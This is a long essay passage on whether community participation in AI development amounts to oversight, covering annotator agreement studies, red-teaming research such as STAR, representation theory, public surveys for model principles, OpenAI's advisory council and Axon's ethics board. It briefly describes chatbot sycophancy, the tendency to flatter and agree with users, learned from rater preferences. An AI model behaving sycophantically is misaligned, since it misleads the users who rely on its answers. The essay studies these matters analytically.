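A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators agreed on 73% of responses. About 26% of their labels were "harmful", and two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree about 61% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly (0.73 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.31, which matches the average Kim and colleagues report.

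The disabled annotators agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping. Kappa was 0.18 for erasure and 0.09 for pity, the latter barely better than chance. The pity figure is rough because it rests on 11 prompts and 33 responses. Kim and colleagues think the disagreement is genuine, since disabled people differ over what counts as pity. Each annotator also gave the highest harm ratings to prompts in categories close to their own disability. A company that asks one disabled tester whether its chatbot is patronising could easily get an answer that another would reject.

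### Whether outsiders would have missed the same harms

Kim and colleagues conclude that people with lived experience catch problems that standard evaluation misses. The most direct test of this would be to have people without disabilities label the same responses. The study instead makes two weaker comparisons.

One comparison is with two automated filters, which flagged only 1% and 2% of the responses that the annotators had labelled harmful. These filters look for hate speech and other openly offensive content, so a company clearly should not rely on them to find bad advice. But a careful sighted person might well object to telling a blind cook to touch a hot pan.

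The other comparison is with the fifth rater, who had experience of red teaming but not of disability. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. However, the fifth rater judged only the disputed responses, each of which one annotator had called harmful and another had called safe. The annotators had therefore called these responses harmful half the time, while the fifth rater did so for 57 of the 143, or 40%. Lived experience could explain that gap, but so could one person's stricter idea of what counts as harm. The arrangement is also odd for a benchmark with this aim, because someone without lived experience settled every disagreement among the people who had it.

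An older study, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), compared insiders' and outsiders' judgments for race and gender. It collected 8,360 conversations in January 2024 in which 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its rules. In some of these, the attacker had to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Black women. Members of that group normally judged the result, and a member of the group also settled serious disagreements. Outsiders judged some of the conversations for comparison.

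Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, and outsiders in 39%. (The paper's main text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) The difference came mostly from hate speech, which group members flagged in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only 17% of the conversations were rated by both groups, so differences between the conversations may account for part of the result.

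A higher count does not prove better detection, because there is no independent record of which remarks were hateful. Group members more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot let a user's prejudiced remark pass. Still, people's own judgement is the most direct evidence a developer can get of whether they will find remarks about themselves hateful.

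Attackers who belonged to the targeted group were not clearly better at provoking these failures. They broke the assigned rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for outsiders, and the difference was not statistically significant. But Weidinger and colleagues told every attacker which rule to break and which group to target, so attackers had less use for their own experience than participants in the DisaBench workshops, who had to think of the harms themselves. The measured advantage of insiders is therefore modest and is in how they judge hate speech. They may have a larger advantage in thinking of questions that nobody else would ask, but neither study measured it.

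### Harms that personal experience reveals poorly

Even a well-trained and varied group of participants would miss some harms, because the evidence does not appear in any one person's use of the product. Rare failures are the simplest example. A chatbot might respond well to 10,000 messages about self-harm and then encourage self-harm in reply to the next, and a few dozen testers would probably never see that. Developers can look for such failures by running many thousands of simulated conversations before release, and by monitoring real conversations and incident reports afterwards. People with lived experience can make the simulations more realistic. For 26 of the DisaBench prompts, for instance, a language model drafted variations on a basic question for different disabilities, and a disability specialist then revised each draft.

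Dependence on a companion chatbot can take months to develop, and the user may enjoy the process. The Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed show that people can describe it later, so a former user may be a better guide than a new tester. But these accounts cannot establish how common dependence is. They also cannot show whether the chatbot caused it, since teenagers who are already lonely may be more likely to use one heavily. To find out, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who have no companion chatbot, or who have a version with limits on its use. The ritonavir trial used the same kind of comparison between groups.

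Unequal treatment can be invisible to the person who receives it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models associated speakers of African-American English with less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. A job-seeker who gets a poor suggestion cannot know that the same question in another dialect would have brought a better one. Developers can detect such differences by sending a model many pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. In Weidinger and colleagues' data, the chatbot was not significantly worse about any single race or gender, but a statistical analysis of combinations of race and gender found that it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a pattern that a rater reading one conversation at a time could not have seen.

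Security flaws are also hard to detect by using a product. One of the peer specialists whom Peng and colleagues consulted worried that a hacker would find "all your information in one place". Participants also pointed out how sensitive the information would be, since clients may have to disclose their immigration status, criminal record or medical history. Developers can learn from these comments what most needs protecting, but not whether the database is exposed. Security specialists find that out by reviewing the code and trying to break in.

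Affected people know more about misuse by others, at least when it resembles what has already happened to them. Participants in the DisaBench workshops observed that models reason in more discriminatory ways when a question is written from an employer's or a policymaker's point of view, and Kim and colleagues turned this into a method of attack. New kinds of abuse are harder for affected people to foresee. A teenager who likes her companion chatbot may not know how an adult could use the same app to approach children. Developers look for such dangers through threat modelling, working out who might want to abuse a product and how. They can also hire red-teamers who investigate that kind of abuse professionally, and watch for suspicious patterns across accounts after release.

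Personal experience is least helpful with dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Nearly everyone is a potential victim, but very few people could tell whether an answer about microbiology supplies a step that an attacker was missing, so specialists have to judge this. Weidinger and colleagues also used specialists for less extreme risks, sending conversations about medicine to medical professionals. Researchers can also test for dangerous capabilities by running controlled trials in which novices attempt a harmless substitute task with or without the model. A small company that rents its language model would usually have to rely on the supplier to test for such capabilities.

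## Whom the participants speak for

An autistic adult who helps a company develop a chatbot may be very good at spotting faults in her own conversations with it. But when the company cites her involvement as a sign of safety, it assumes that she also speaks for thousands of customers she has never met.

### Resembling a group and acting for it

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several senses in which one person can represent another, including two that are easy to confuse. A descriptive representative resembles the group, for example by sharing its background or experiences. A substantive representative acts on the group's behalf and in its interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin held that people should choose representatives for what they do rather than what they look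 like. She also thought that descriptive representation left no room for accountability. A woman still resembles other women whatever she does in their name, so the resemblance gives them no way to correct or replace her.

The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows that someone can share a group's identity without representing its interests. In 2014 the city switched its supply to the Flint River, and residents ended up with lead in their water. The philosopher Táíwò points out in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* that the emergency manager who ran the city at the time was Black, like many of the people the water poisoned.

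The chatbot's co-designers are autistic, but they may differ from autistic teenagers in age, sex and most other respects. To act for those teenagers, they would need to find out what the teenagers want and be accountable to them for the result. The developer usually picks the participants, and the wider group has no say. An organisation whose autistic members elect its officers comes closer to representation in Pitkin's sense.

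### How people reach the room

Táíwò's essay argues that people who reach positions of influence often get there because they differ from those they are then asked to represent. It opens with a journalist who offered to give him a story because he is Black and she is not, though he had not lived through what it described either. His Nigerian parents had entered the United States under an immigration law that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him into advanced classes and then university. This background made his life unlike the lives she wanted to write about, and it had also led to their phone call.

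If he is right, inviting more people does not solve the problem, because participants who arrive by the same route will share whatever that route selects for.

Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 participatory AI projects found their participants. Twenty-two went through organisations such as charities, universities, social services and employers. Seventeen used channels such as advertisements, social media and online work platforms, ten used personal contacts, and six recruited at events. Some projects used several methods. A system's intended users took part in 24 projects, but the people it would make decisions about took part in only 14. For 20 projects, the published accounts did not explain how the researchers recruited one or more of the groups. Kim and colleagues chose the projects for variety, so these counts are a poor guide to how common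 each method is elsewhere.

The team also interviewed five researchers, found through its own contacts. All five relied heavily on personal networks. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without finding a partner. Another suspected that some refusals stem from distrust of universities. Researchers tend not to publish failed attempts, so readers learn least about the communities most opposed to working with researchers.

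Each way of recruiting participants leaves out different people. A charity for autistic families mostly reaches families who have a diagnosis and have asked for help. An employee network, like the one DisaBench used to find its disabled contributors, reaches only people with jobs. Longer projects favour people with free time, although some of the 37 projects reduced this barrier by meeting online and at flexible hours. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, argue that participatory projects also tend to overlook people indirectly connected to a system. One of their 12 interviewees had become an activist after a frustrating time as a data worker, and a company that surveyed only its current data workers would not hear from her.

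The same thing happens when a company recruits from its existing users. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers try the chatbot and it harms 100 of them. Eighty of those 100 stop using it, as do 300 of the others. Of the 620 who remain, 20, or about 3%, have been harmed. If the company picks 12 current users at random for its panel, there is a 67% chance that none of them has been harmed. If it picked from everyone who had ever tried the chatbot, the chance would be 28%. Users who become dependent on the chatbot are instead overrepresented, because they stay, but they may not yet regard their dependence as a harm.

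The terms of participation filter people further. Payment lets people take part who could not otherwise afford to, and one of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that community organisations and their staff need paying as well. But a participant who hopes for another contract has a reason to be agreeable. Confidentiality agreements can do more damage to representation. A family suing the company is unlikely to sign one, and a teenager who has promised not to discuss the product cannot ask her friends what they think of it or tell them afterwards what she said on their behalf.

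### What one unrepresentative person can establish

One researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues left an affected group out of a study because the approvals could have added years to it, and regretted doing so. The researcher thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Táíwò similarly concedes that deferring to the marginalised person who happens to be present is often an improvement on what came before, and that this person may well know more than anyone else there.

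Political theorists have given reasons to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Anne Phillips's argument that members of an excluded group can raise interests that everyone else has overlooked. Jane Mansbridge holds that having members of a group as its representatives is most valuable in circumstances that include mistrust and interests that people have not yet fully articulated. Both apply to autistic teenagers and companion chatbots, which are so new that nobody has a settled list of what these users need from them.

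How much representativeness matters depends on what the company wants to conclude. If one autistic tester shows that the chatbot gives dangerous advice, that finding holds even though she is a 40-year-old lawyer. If she finds nothing wrong, her result is evidence about other people only to the extent that they would use the chatbot and react to it as she did. A biased panel can therefore find faults but can't show that a product has none, which is what the company is trying to show when it tells a parent that autistic people took part.

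A biased panel can make things worse when members of the group want incompatible things. Iris Marion Young gives the example of a Latino representative who inadvertently speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Similarly, autistic adults who find reminders to take a break patronising might ask the chatbot company to remove them, and the company might then remove them for 13-year-olds as well.

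Táíwò's own remedy is to create different settings for participation. In Flint, for example, state officials insisted that the water was safe. Residents who had noticed its colour and smell recruited scientists with laboratories, gave neighbours sampling kits and showed that the official report was wrong. The residents did not have to be typical of the city, because the samples came from other people's taps as well as their own. A chatbot company could similarly give autistic teenagers the means to collect reports of problems from a much wider group of users.

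### Autism: three groups who claim to know

Parents, clinicians and autistic people can each claim to speak for an autistic child, and they may want different things from the same feature. One example is an alert that tells parents when a teenager mentions suicide to the chatbot. The parents in Yu and colleagues' study tended to treat any such mention as high risk, so many would presumably want the alert. Weinberger, who is autistic and values companion chatbots as a place to rehearse difficult conversations, warns that alerts could also reveal a teenager's sexual orientation or gender identity to a family it is not safe to tell. Some young people confide in a chatbot because they do not trust the adults around them.

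Weinberger would instead have the chatbot offer a crisis line staffed by people, and pass on only what the user agrees to share. Some parents would find that far too little. Weinberger also wants end-to-end encryption, which would stop even the company from reading conversations. Encryption would protect the teenager's secrets but make it harder to discover from the logs that the chatbot had encouraged self-harm.

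Clinicians have different priorities too. Catherine Lord has proposed that such products pass rigorous trials. Those trials would give families much better evidence, but they could delay for years something that autistic people already find useful.

Autistic people differ so much that being autistic does not settle who should speak for them. A self-advocate who publishes articles on policy may know little about the daily life of a child who does not speak, while that child's parent may know a great deal. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that outsiders may sometimes represent a group informally, for example when members are shut out, when the task would burden them too heavily, when they ask an outsider to do it, or when they would have to reveal their membership and risk serious harm. The last condition might cover a teenager who has told nobody at school about her diagnosis. These conditions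 give the company a reason to consult parents about children who cannot take part, but they do not justify consulting only parents when autistic teenagers are willing to come.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, with GPT-5. *Counterfeit Companionship*, by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, says that users who had become emotionally attached to the old model protested strongly, and that OpenAI restored it for paying users. By mid-September, according to Weinberger, a family was suing the company, alleging that their son's use of GPT-4o had led to his suicide. Public Citizen had already urged OpenAI to suspend the model's voice feature. The group considers companion products unsafe, especially for children, and notes that the American Psychological Association recommends that teenagers not use them.

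The people who protested and the family who sued both belonged to the affected community. A panel of regular users that August might well have asked for GPT-4o back, and that request would have honestly reflected what they wanted.

The participants were not necessarily wrong about their own lives. Public Citizen cites a survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% of whom credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. It also cites a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT of nearly 1,000 people, in which those who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. Neither finding is decisive, because the first relies on the students' own judgment of what helped them and the second does not show that the chatbot caused the loneliness.

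OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The users most attached to a companion are likely to talk to it longest, so those who most want to keep it may also be the most exposed when its safeguards fail.

What people want and what is safe for them can also diverge during training. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Researchers at Anthropic attribute it partly to the people who rate a model's answers, who like agreement, as everyone does, and so teach the model to agree. In this account, the raters report their preferences accurately, and the product gets worse because the developer follows them. Ratings cannot be the whole cause, because models have also shown sycophancy before this stage of training.

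Pitkin's theory allows for this. She defined representing as acting in the interest of the represented "in a manner responsive to them", and she recognised that something can be good for people whether or not they want it. A representative therefore has to consider people's interests as well as respond to their wishes. However, there is no agreed way to measure interests, so many political scientists study stated preferences instead. Parents, companies and campaigners can also override a group's wishes by claiming to know what is good for it. In the chatbot's case, it is sensible to treat users' wishes as strong evidence of what the product is worth to them, and to look elsewhere for evidence of whether it harms them.

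### Choosing people by survey

A developer can sample the general public instead of seeking out the people its product affects most. In the best-known early attempt, in 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles used to train a language model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* says the team considered starting with affinity groups such as Black in AI, but decided a representative sample of American adults was a reasonable and manageable first step.

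*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a study whose 1,002 participants matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the survey company's tools could not track it. The researchers screened out people who had not recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends, because people without that familiarity had submitted confused or off-topic statements in a pilot. Participants proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them.

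To choose among the principles, the researchers first used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, and found two. They then scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated chance that a member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other supported would score 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. Huang and colleagues chose this measure to guard against the tyranny of the majority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a fair description for small groups. Suppose 3% of each opinion group were autistic, all of them opposed a principle, and everyone else supported it. The principle would score 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, and pass easily. The formula protects groups that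 vote differently across many questions, so it would not protect a small minority with a strong objection to one principle.

Participants in a general sample can still support a minority's interests. The public's constitution included a principle that the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, which had no close match in Anthropic's own version. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested, with an especially large improvement for disability. But the sample included no one under 18. The participants could speak, roughly, for American adults in 2023 who were already following the news about AI, and on broad principles rather than on how an AI companion affects a lonely teenager.

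Two years later, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) covered more countries and asked about specific answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The company compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply its Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI cautions that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec, so the figure is an imperfect measure of public support for the document.

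The participants also judged each response in isolation. OpenAI gives the example of erotica, which they assessed without having to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance, the considerations that matter most for a companion chatbot. The company adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists such exercises among the ways the company gathers public feedback.

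Combining the answers removed some of the disagreement. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria that these participants had rated or written for 986 prompts, along with a short version that keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary, and the short version mentions neither. Hitzig and colleagues say that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants, and that the crowd's preferences may conflict with safety.

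A survey of the general public suits questions that concern everyone in roughly the same way, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in politics, but it is a poor way to find harms that fall on a few people. If 3% of a sample of 1,000 adults were autistic, it would include 30 autistic people, perhaps none of whom had ever used an AI companion. Interviewing 30 autistic teenagers recruited through a charity would tell a developer far more about what can go wrong, though not how often it does. To learn both, the developer would have to recruit a large number of people from the affected group separately, including some who had stopped using the product.

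### Simulated participants

Language models offer a cheap way to simulate people who are missing from panels. Steele and colleagues have proposed Panelyze, a platform that uses Anthropic's Claude to simulate a patient panel for health research, including its chair. They argue that real panels draw too heavily on majority groups and miss marginalised people, and they present the simulation as a first pass that would improve later work with human patients.

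Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, accept that real panels miss some groups but reject using AI models to stand in for them. They call it a category error to treat a model's output as a substitute for lived experience, because the model produces text from patterns in its training data. That data may underrepresent or distort the same groups that real panels miss. Models also generate false information and tend to give users the answers they expect, which is a serious defect in a panel meant to challenge researchers. The paper is an argument and reports no experiment, and three of its four authors work professionally in public involvement, so they have a stake in the outcome.

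Some of these faults may shrink as models improve, as Lammons and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could measure how serious these faults are by putting the same questions to simulated and real panels and comparing the concerns each raised. But two of their objections would apply even to a perfect imitation. Researchers learn by talking to people who can question their assumptions, and the people the panel is supposed to include would still be absent from the decision.

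Pitkin's distinction helps explain the second objection. A simulated autistic teenager might closely resemble real ones, but no autistic teenager chose it or can correct it. A developer can reasonably use simulated users to produce many variations of a test question if a person with relevant knowledge revises the questions, as in DisaBench. Lammons and colleagues found no clear description of a substantive role for patients or the public in designing Panelyze or judging its output.

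## Whether participation amounts to oversight

Even if the chatbot company recruits well and its panel represents autistic teenagers about as accurately as any panel could, the fourth premise still requires that the panel's input changed the product. A company can usually point to some small suggestion it adopted, but the parent and the school would care more about whether anyone outside the company could have delayed or stopped the launch.

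OpenAI and Axon, an American police technology firm, have both continued with products that their own advisory boards opposed. The boards consisted mainly of professional experts, so these are not cases of community participation. The cases are still a useful comparison, because a company should find it harder to ignore well-known specialists than a group of teenagers serving on the same terms.

### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

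On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of outside specialists to advise it on how its products affect people's emotions and mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) names six members: five researchers in fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction, and a former paediatrician who had run a health foundation. In later press reports, the number is eight. OpenAI chose the members for their expertise rather than to represent users.

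Their job was to advise, ask questions and help define what healthy interactions with AI look like. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," OpenAI wrote. It had already consulted some of them informally about parental controls for ChatGPT. OpenAI says they helped it decide which controls to build first and influenced the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. The members therefore influenced the product, but on a feature OpenAI had already decided to build.

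Within hours of OpenAI introducing the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI planned to launch the feature, later known as "adult mode", that December. When critics objected, Altman compared the feature to R-rated films and said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025).

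OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members reportedly opposed it unanimously. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would gain access. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said the company could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead, and it kept working on the feature. These details come from the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report describes a vote, whereas Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes only a unanimous warning.

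The Journal also reported that OpenAI's age-detection system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so a 12% error rate across all of them would have let in about 12 million. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Anyone overseeing the launch would have needed to know that error rate and to have a limit on it set in advance.

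OpenAI postponed adult mode again in early March, saying it had higher priorities. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that OpenAI confirmed this, saying there was too little evidence about the effects of erotic chats and attachment to AI, and that it wanted to concentrate on products such as coding assistants.

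Much of the rest comes from unnamed Financial Times sources, who said that engineers had struggled to make the models produce erotica without also producing scenes of incest or bestiality. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". Employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission, and a senior employee left over it. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In September 2026 adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

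The council's effect is impossible to isolate. Its objection clearly was not enough by itself, because OpenAI continued with the plan for about two more months. Investors, employees, lawsuits and technical failures then pushed the company in the same direction, and some employees shared the council's worries. The heise online article *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* describes criticism from investors and resistance inside the company as reportedly decisive. To tell whether the council mattered, one would have to know what those investors and employees had heard about its advice, and whether they would have objected without it.

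One reading is that the council gave advice but had no power. OpenAI overruled a unanimous objection from experts it had chosen, and stopped only when the feature no longer seemed worthwhile. It would probably have launched adult mode despite the same advice if the age checks had worked and investors had been keen.

Another is that the advice helped people who did have power, because once the Journal had published the warning, any doubtful employee or investor could cite the company's own advisers. The research that OpenAI now wants to do first also concerns emotional attachment, one of the council's two main worries. Bovens's ombudsmen have this kind of influence, but they have a right to report to parliament, whereas the council's warning became public through a newspaper.

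Both readings may be partly true, but the council did not exercise oversight under either one. Its members worked elsewhere, but OpenAI had selected them. They learned about adult mode from OpenAI's briefing, had no agreed requirement to check it against, and could not make OpenAI justify its decision.

### Axon's board and the power to resign

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. It was better placed than OpenAI's council in several ways. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided its staff. The board published reports and saw products during development, and its operating principles required Axon to consult it.

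In a 2018 letter published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, civil rights organisations asked Axon's AI ethics board to centre its discussions on people affected by policing technology, including survivors of police violence and mass incarceration. Axon later set up a separate Community Advisory Coalition of community leaders because the board insisted that Axon's ultimate customers should be communities rather than the police.

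Axon's AI ethics board influenced large decisions for some years. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with persuading Axon to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. In 2021, Axon told the board about a plan to mount Tasers on drones. The board considered the plan for more than a year and in May 2022 voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only when it might let them avoid firing a gun.

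According to the Policing Project (2023), members feared that police would misuse the drones, use force more often, and deploy the drones disproportionately in Black and other marginalised communities. They knew that Axon could proceed anyway, so they also proposed safeguards, including that no drone should ever fire autonomously and that police should first get approval from lawmakers.

On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places. The drones would be surrounded by cameras and activated by AI surveillance. The board had never considered this use, and its members had pleaded with Axon to pull back. Nine of them resigned on 6 June, and the company paused the project the same day.

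Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said he had meant to start a conversation. He called it "unfortunate" that ethics board members had left before the company could address their technical questions (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022).

Resigning may have achieved what voting had not, but the cause of the pause is uncertain here too, because the announcement had also led to what EFF calls a large national backlash. Still, resignation is probably a form of power. A company that sets up an ethics board partly to gain credibility loses some of it when the members resign, and the prospect of this may have helped the board to get its way earlier. But members can resign only once, and they lose their access when they do.

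The former members of Axon's ethics board had little influence over the company after they resigned. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon replaced the board with an advisory council led by one of its executive vice presidents. The council advises on a limited number of products a year and, when the article appeared, had put no public reports on its website. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* reports that Smith demonstrated new drone technology on stage at an Axon conference in January 2023, the same week the former members published their reasons for opposing the Taser drone. Axon bought a drone maker that July but had not shipped a Taser drone by the time of its 2022–2023 annual report.

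Even the board's best-known success did not last. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that in December 2025 about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against watch lists of roughly 7,000 people. Axon says that the pilot is early research and that facial recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, which may be a good reason to reconsider. But Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, said that Axon should disclose its evaluations and complained that it was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert scrutiny. A board with continuing oversight powers could have demanded to see those evaluations before the test began.

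A board's resignation also constrains only its own company. EFF reports that another firm planned to test drones, some able to shoot irritants at an attacker, in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

Community participants would usually have much less leverage over a company. Newspapers covered the resignations at Axon partly because the nine who resigned were prominent. If a 15-year-old left the chatbot company's panel, few people would hear of it, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent her from explaining why. A foundation that held Axon shares complained that the company had not sought meaningful input from its Community Advisory Coalition before announcing the school drones. Axon later replaced the coalition along with the ethics board.

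### Boards that can refuse a study

American research ethics boards, known as institutional review boards, give outside members a place on a body with legal power. A board examines a study before it begins and may approve it, require changes or reject it. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved", according to the text reproduced in Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research*. Under the rules in the eCFR, the federal government's online code, the board can also suspend or end a study already under way if it breaks the board's requirements or causes unexpected serious harm.

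The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each board to have at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one with no other tie to the institution. One person can meet both requirements, so the institution's own people may fill every other seat. The boards' independence therefore depends partly on a separate rule that bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest.

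The lay member has far less power than the board. The Food and Drug Administration's parallel rules, also in the eCFR, require a non-scientist to be present whenever the full board meets to review a study, and approval takes a majority of those present. So the board cannot hold that meeting without her, but it can outvote her. Lay members may also see their task narrowly. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a survey at the National Institutes of Health, nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists thought their primary duty was to review the consent form, though only about 25 replied, all from one institution.

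The lay member also does not have to belong to the group under study. A board that regularly reviews research on children or prisoners must consider including someone experienced in working with them. For research on children, that could be a child psychologist.

These boards carry out oversight, but their strength comes from legal powers and a written standard, and the public has a small part in them. Their example suggests that affected people might gain more from a few seats on a body that can refuse a product than from a panel of their own that can only advise. But an ordinary product launch does not need a board's approval, because the federal rules cover only research that the government funds or regulates.

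Where no such board exists, a community could still appoint its own expert. An organisation run by autistic people might persuade the chatbot company to admit an evaluator who reports to the organisation's members, much as residents in Philadelphia hired technicians who answered to them. If the evaluator had a right to publish the findings, the company could no longer decide alone what outsiders learned about the product, though the evaluator still could not stop a release.

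### When the community is the developer

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster behind the 300 hours of recordings described earlier, belongs to tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It develops speech tools itself and decides who else may use the data. It can refuse outside companies access to the recordings, and has done so. This puts it in a stronger position than any advisory board and satisfies the fourth premise almost by definition, because the participants do not have to persuade a developer to listen.

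Community ownership differs from oversight, which requires scrutiny by someone independent of the developer. If a community-owned speech tool works badly for elderly speakers of one dialect, they may be able to complain to people they know and trust, and to raise the matter with their tribe, which few customers of a technology company can do. But the organisation that built the tool would be judging its own work. Community ownership makes conflicts of interest between the developer and the community less likely, but minorities within the community may still need an outsider to turn to.

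Some projects try to separate the two roles. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an OECD.AI essay by a New York University researcher, describes a voice-based crisis-reporting system in Malawi. The university's team and local partners are designing it so that community councils will oversee how it handles data, when its model changes and where it is deployed. In the Philippines, a similar project aims to let Indigenous communities control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge.

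The researcher calls these projects early experiments and acknowledges their difficulties. Travel, translation and payments to participants in Malawi cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. Community decisions take time, which is a serious problem in an emergency. Gender, age and ethnicity also affect how much influence each member has on a council. The projects offer a design for community oversight, but it is too early to know how well it works.

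### Whether participants could be overseers

The definition of oversight does not require professional credentials. Juries of ordinary people decide criminal cases after hearing experts, without having to analyse DNA evidence themselves. People from the affected community also have a motive that a company's staff may lack, since they suffer the harm if a product goes wrong and earn nothing when it launches on time. They may recognise harms that a technical evaluator would not think to look for. If they had independence, access, a standard and power, they would be overseers as fully as any inspector.

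For the chatbot, this might mean a council of autistic teenagers, former users and parents. Autistic-led organisations would choose the members and could replace them, and the company could not cut the council's budget after an unwelcome finding. The council would have its own analyst and access to incident records and random samples of conversations with the names removed.

The council would also need a standard written in advance. For example, the chatbot might have to offer a crisis line in at least 99% of long conversations in which a user mentions suicide. The analyst could then check 300 such conversations chosen at random. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the chatbot met the standard at that time. If the chatbot did not meet the standard, the council would need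 the power to keep it from minors until the company had fixed it, or at least to publish the result and require the company to respond publicly.

The council's role would have to continue after launch. The OECD.AI essay argues that participation tends to happen early in a project, after which control returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. Each later change to the model or its data is another decision, and "we consulted the community" can become a justification for decisions the community never saw.

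Few companies would volunteer for all of this, and a company that did could change its mind unless a contract or a law prevented it. A more basic objection to the proposal is that people who helped build a product are poorly placed to judge it. A teenager who had spent six months helping to write the chatbot's crisis message would know the engineers and be proud of the message, and she might hope that the company would hire her again. She could be honest and still go easy on it. She would also probably overlook any dangers in her review that she had overlooked while designing it.

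The objection is a good reason to keep the roles apart, and research ethics boards have a workable rule for doing so. A member with a conflicting interest may give the board information but may not take part in the review. The teenager could likewise explain to the council how the crisis message came about and where she thinks it is weak, then leave the decision to people who had not worked on it. However, these reviewers would know less about the product, and a small community may not have enough willing people for two groups.

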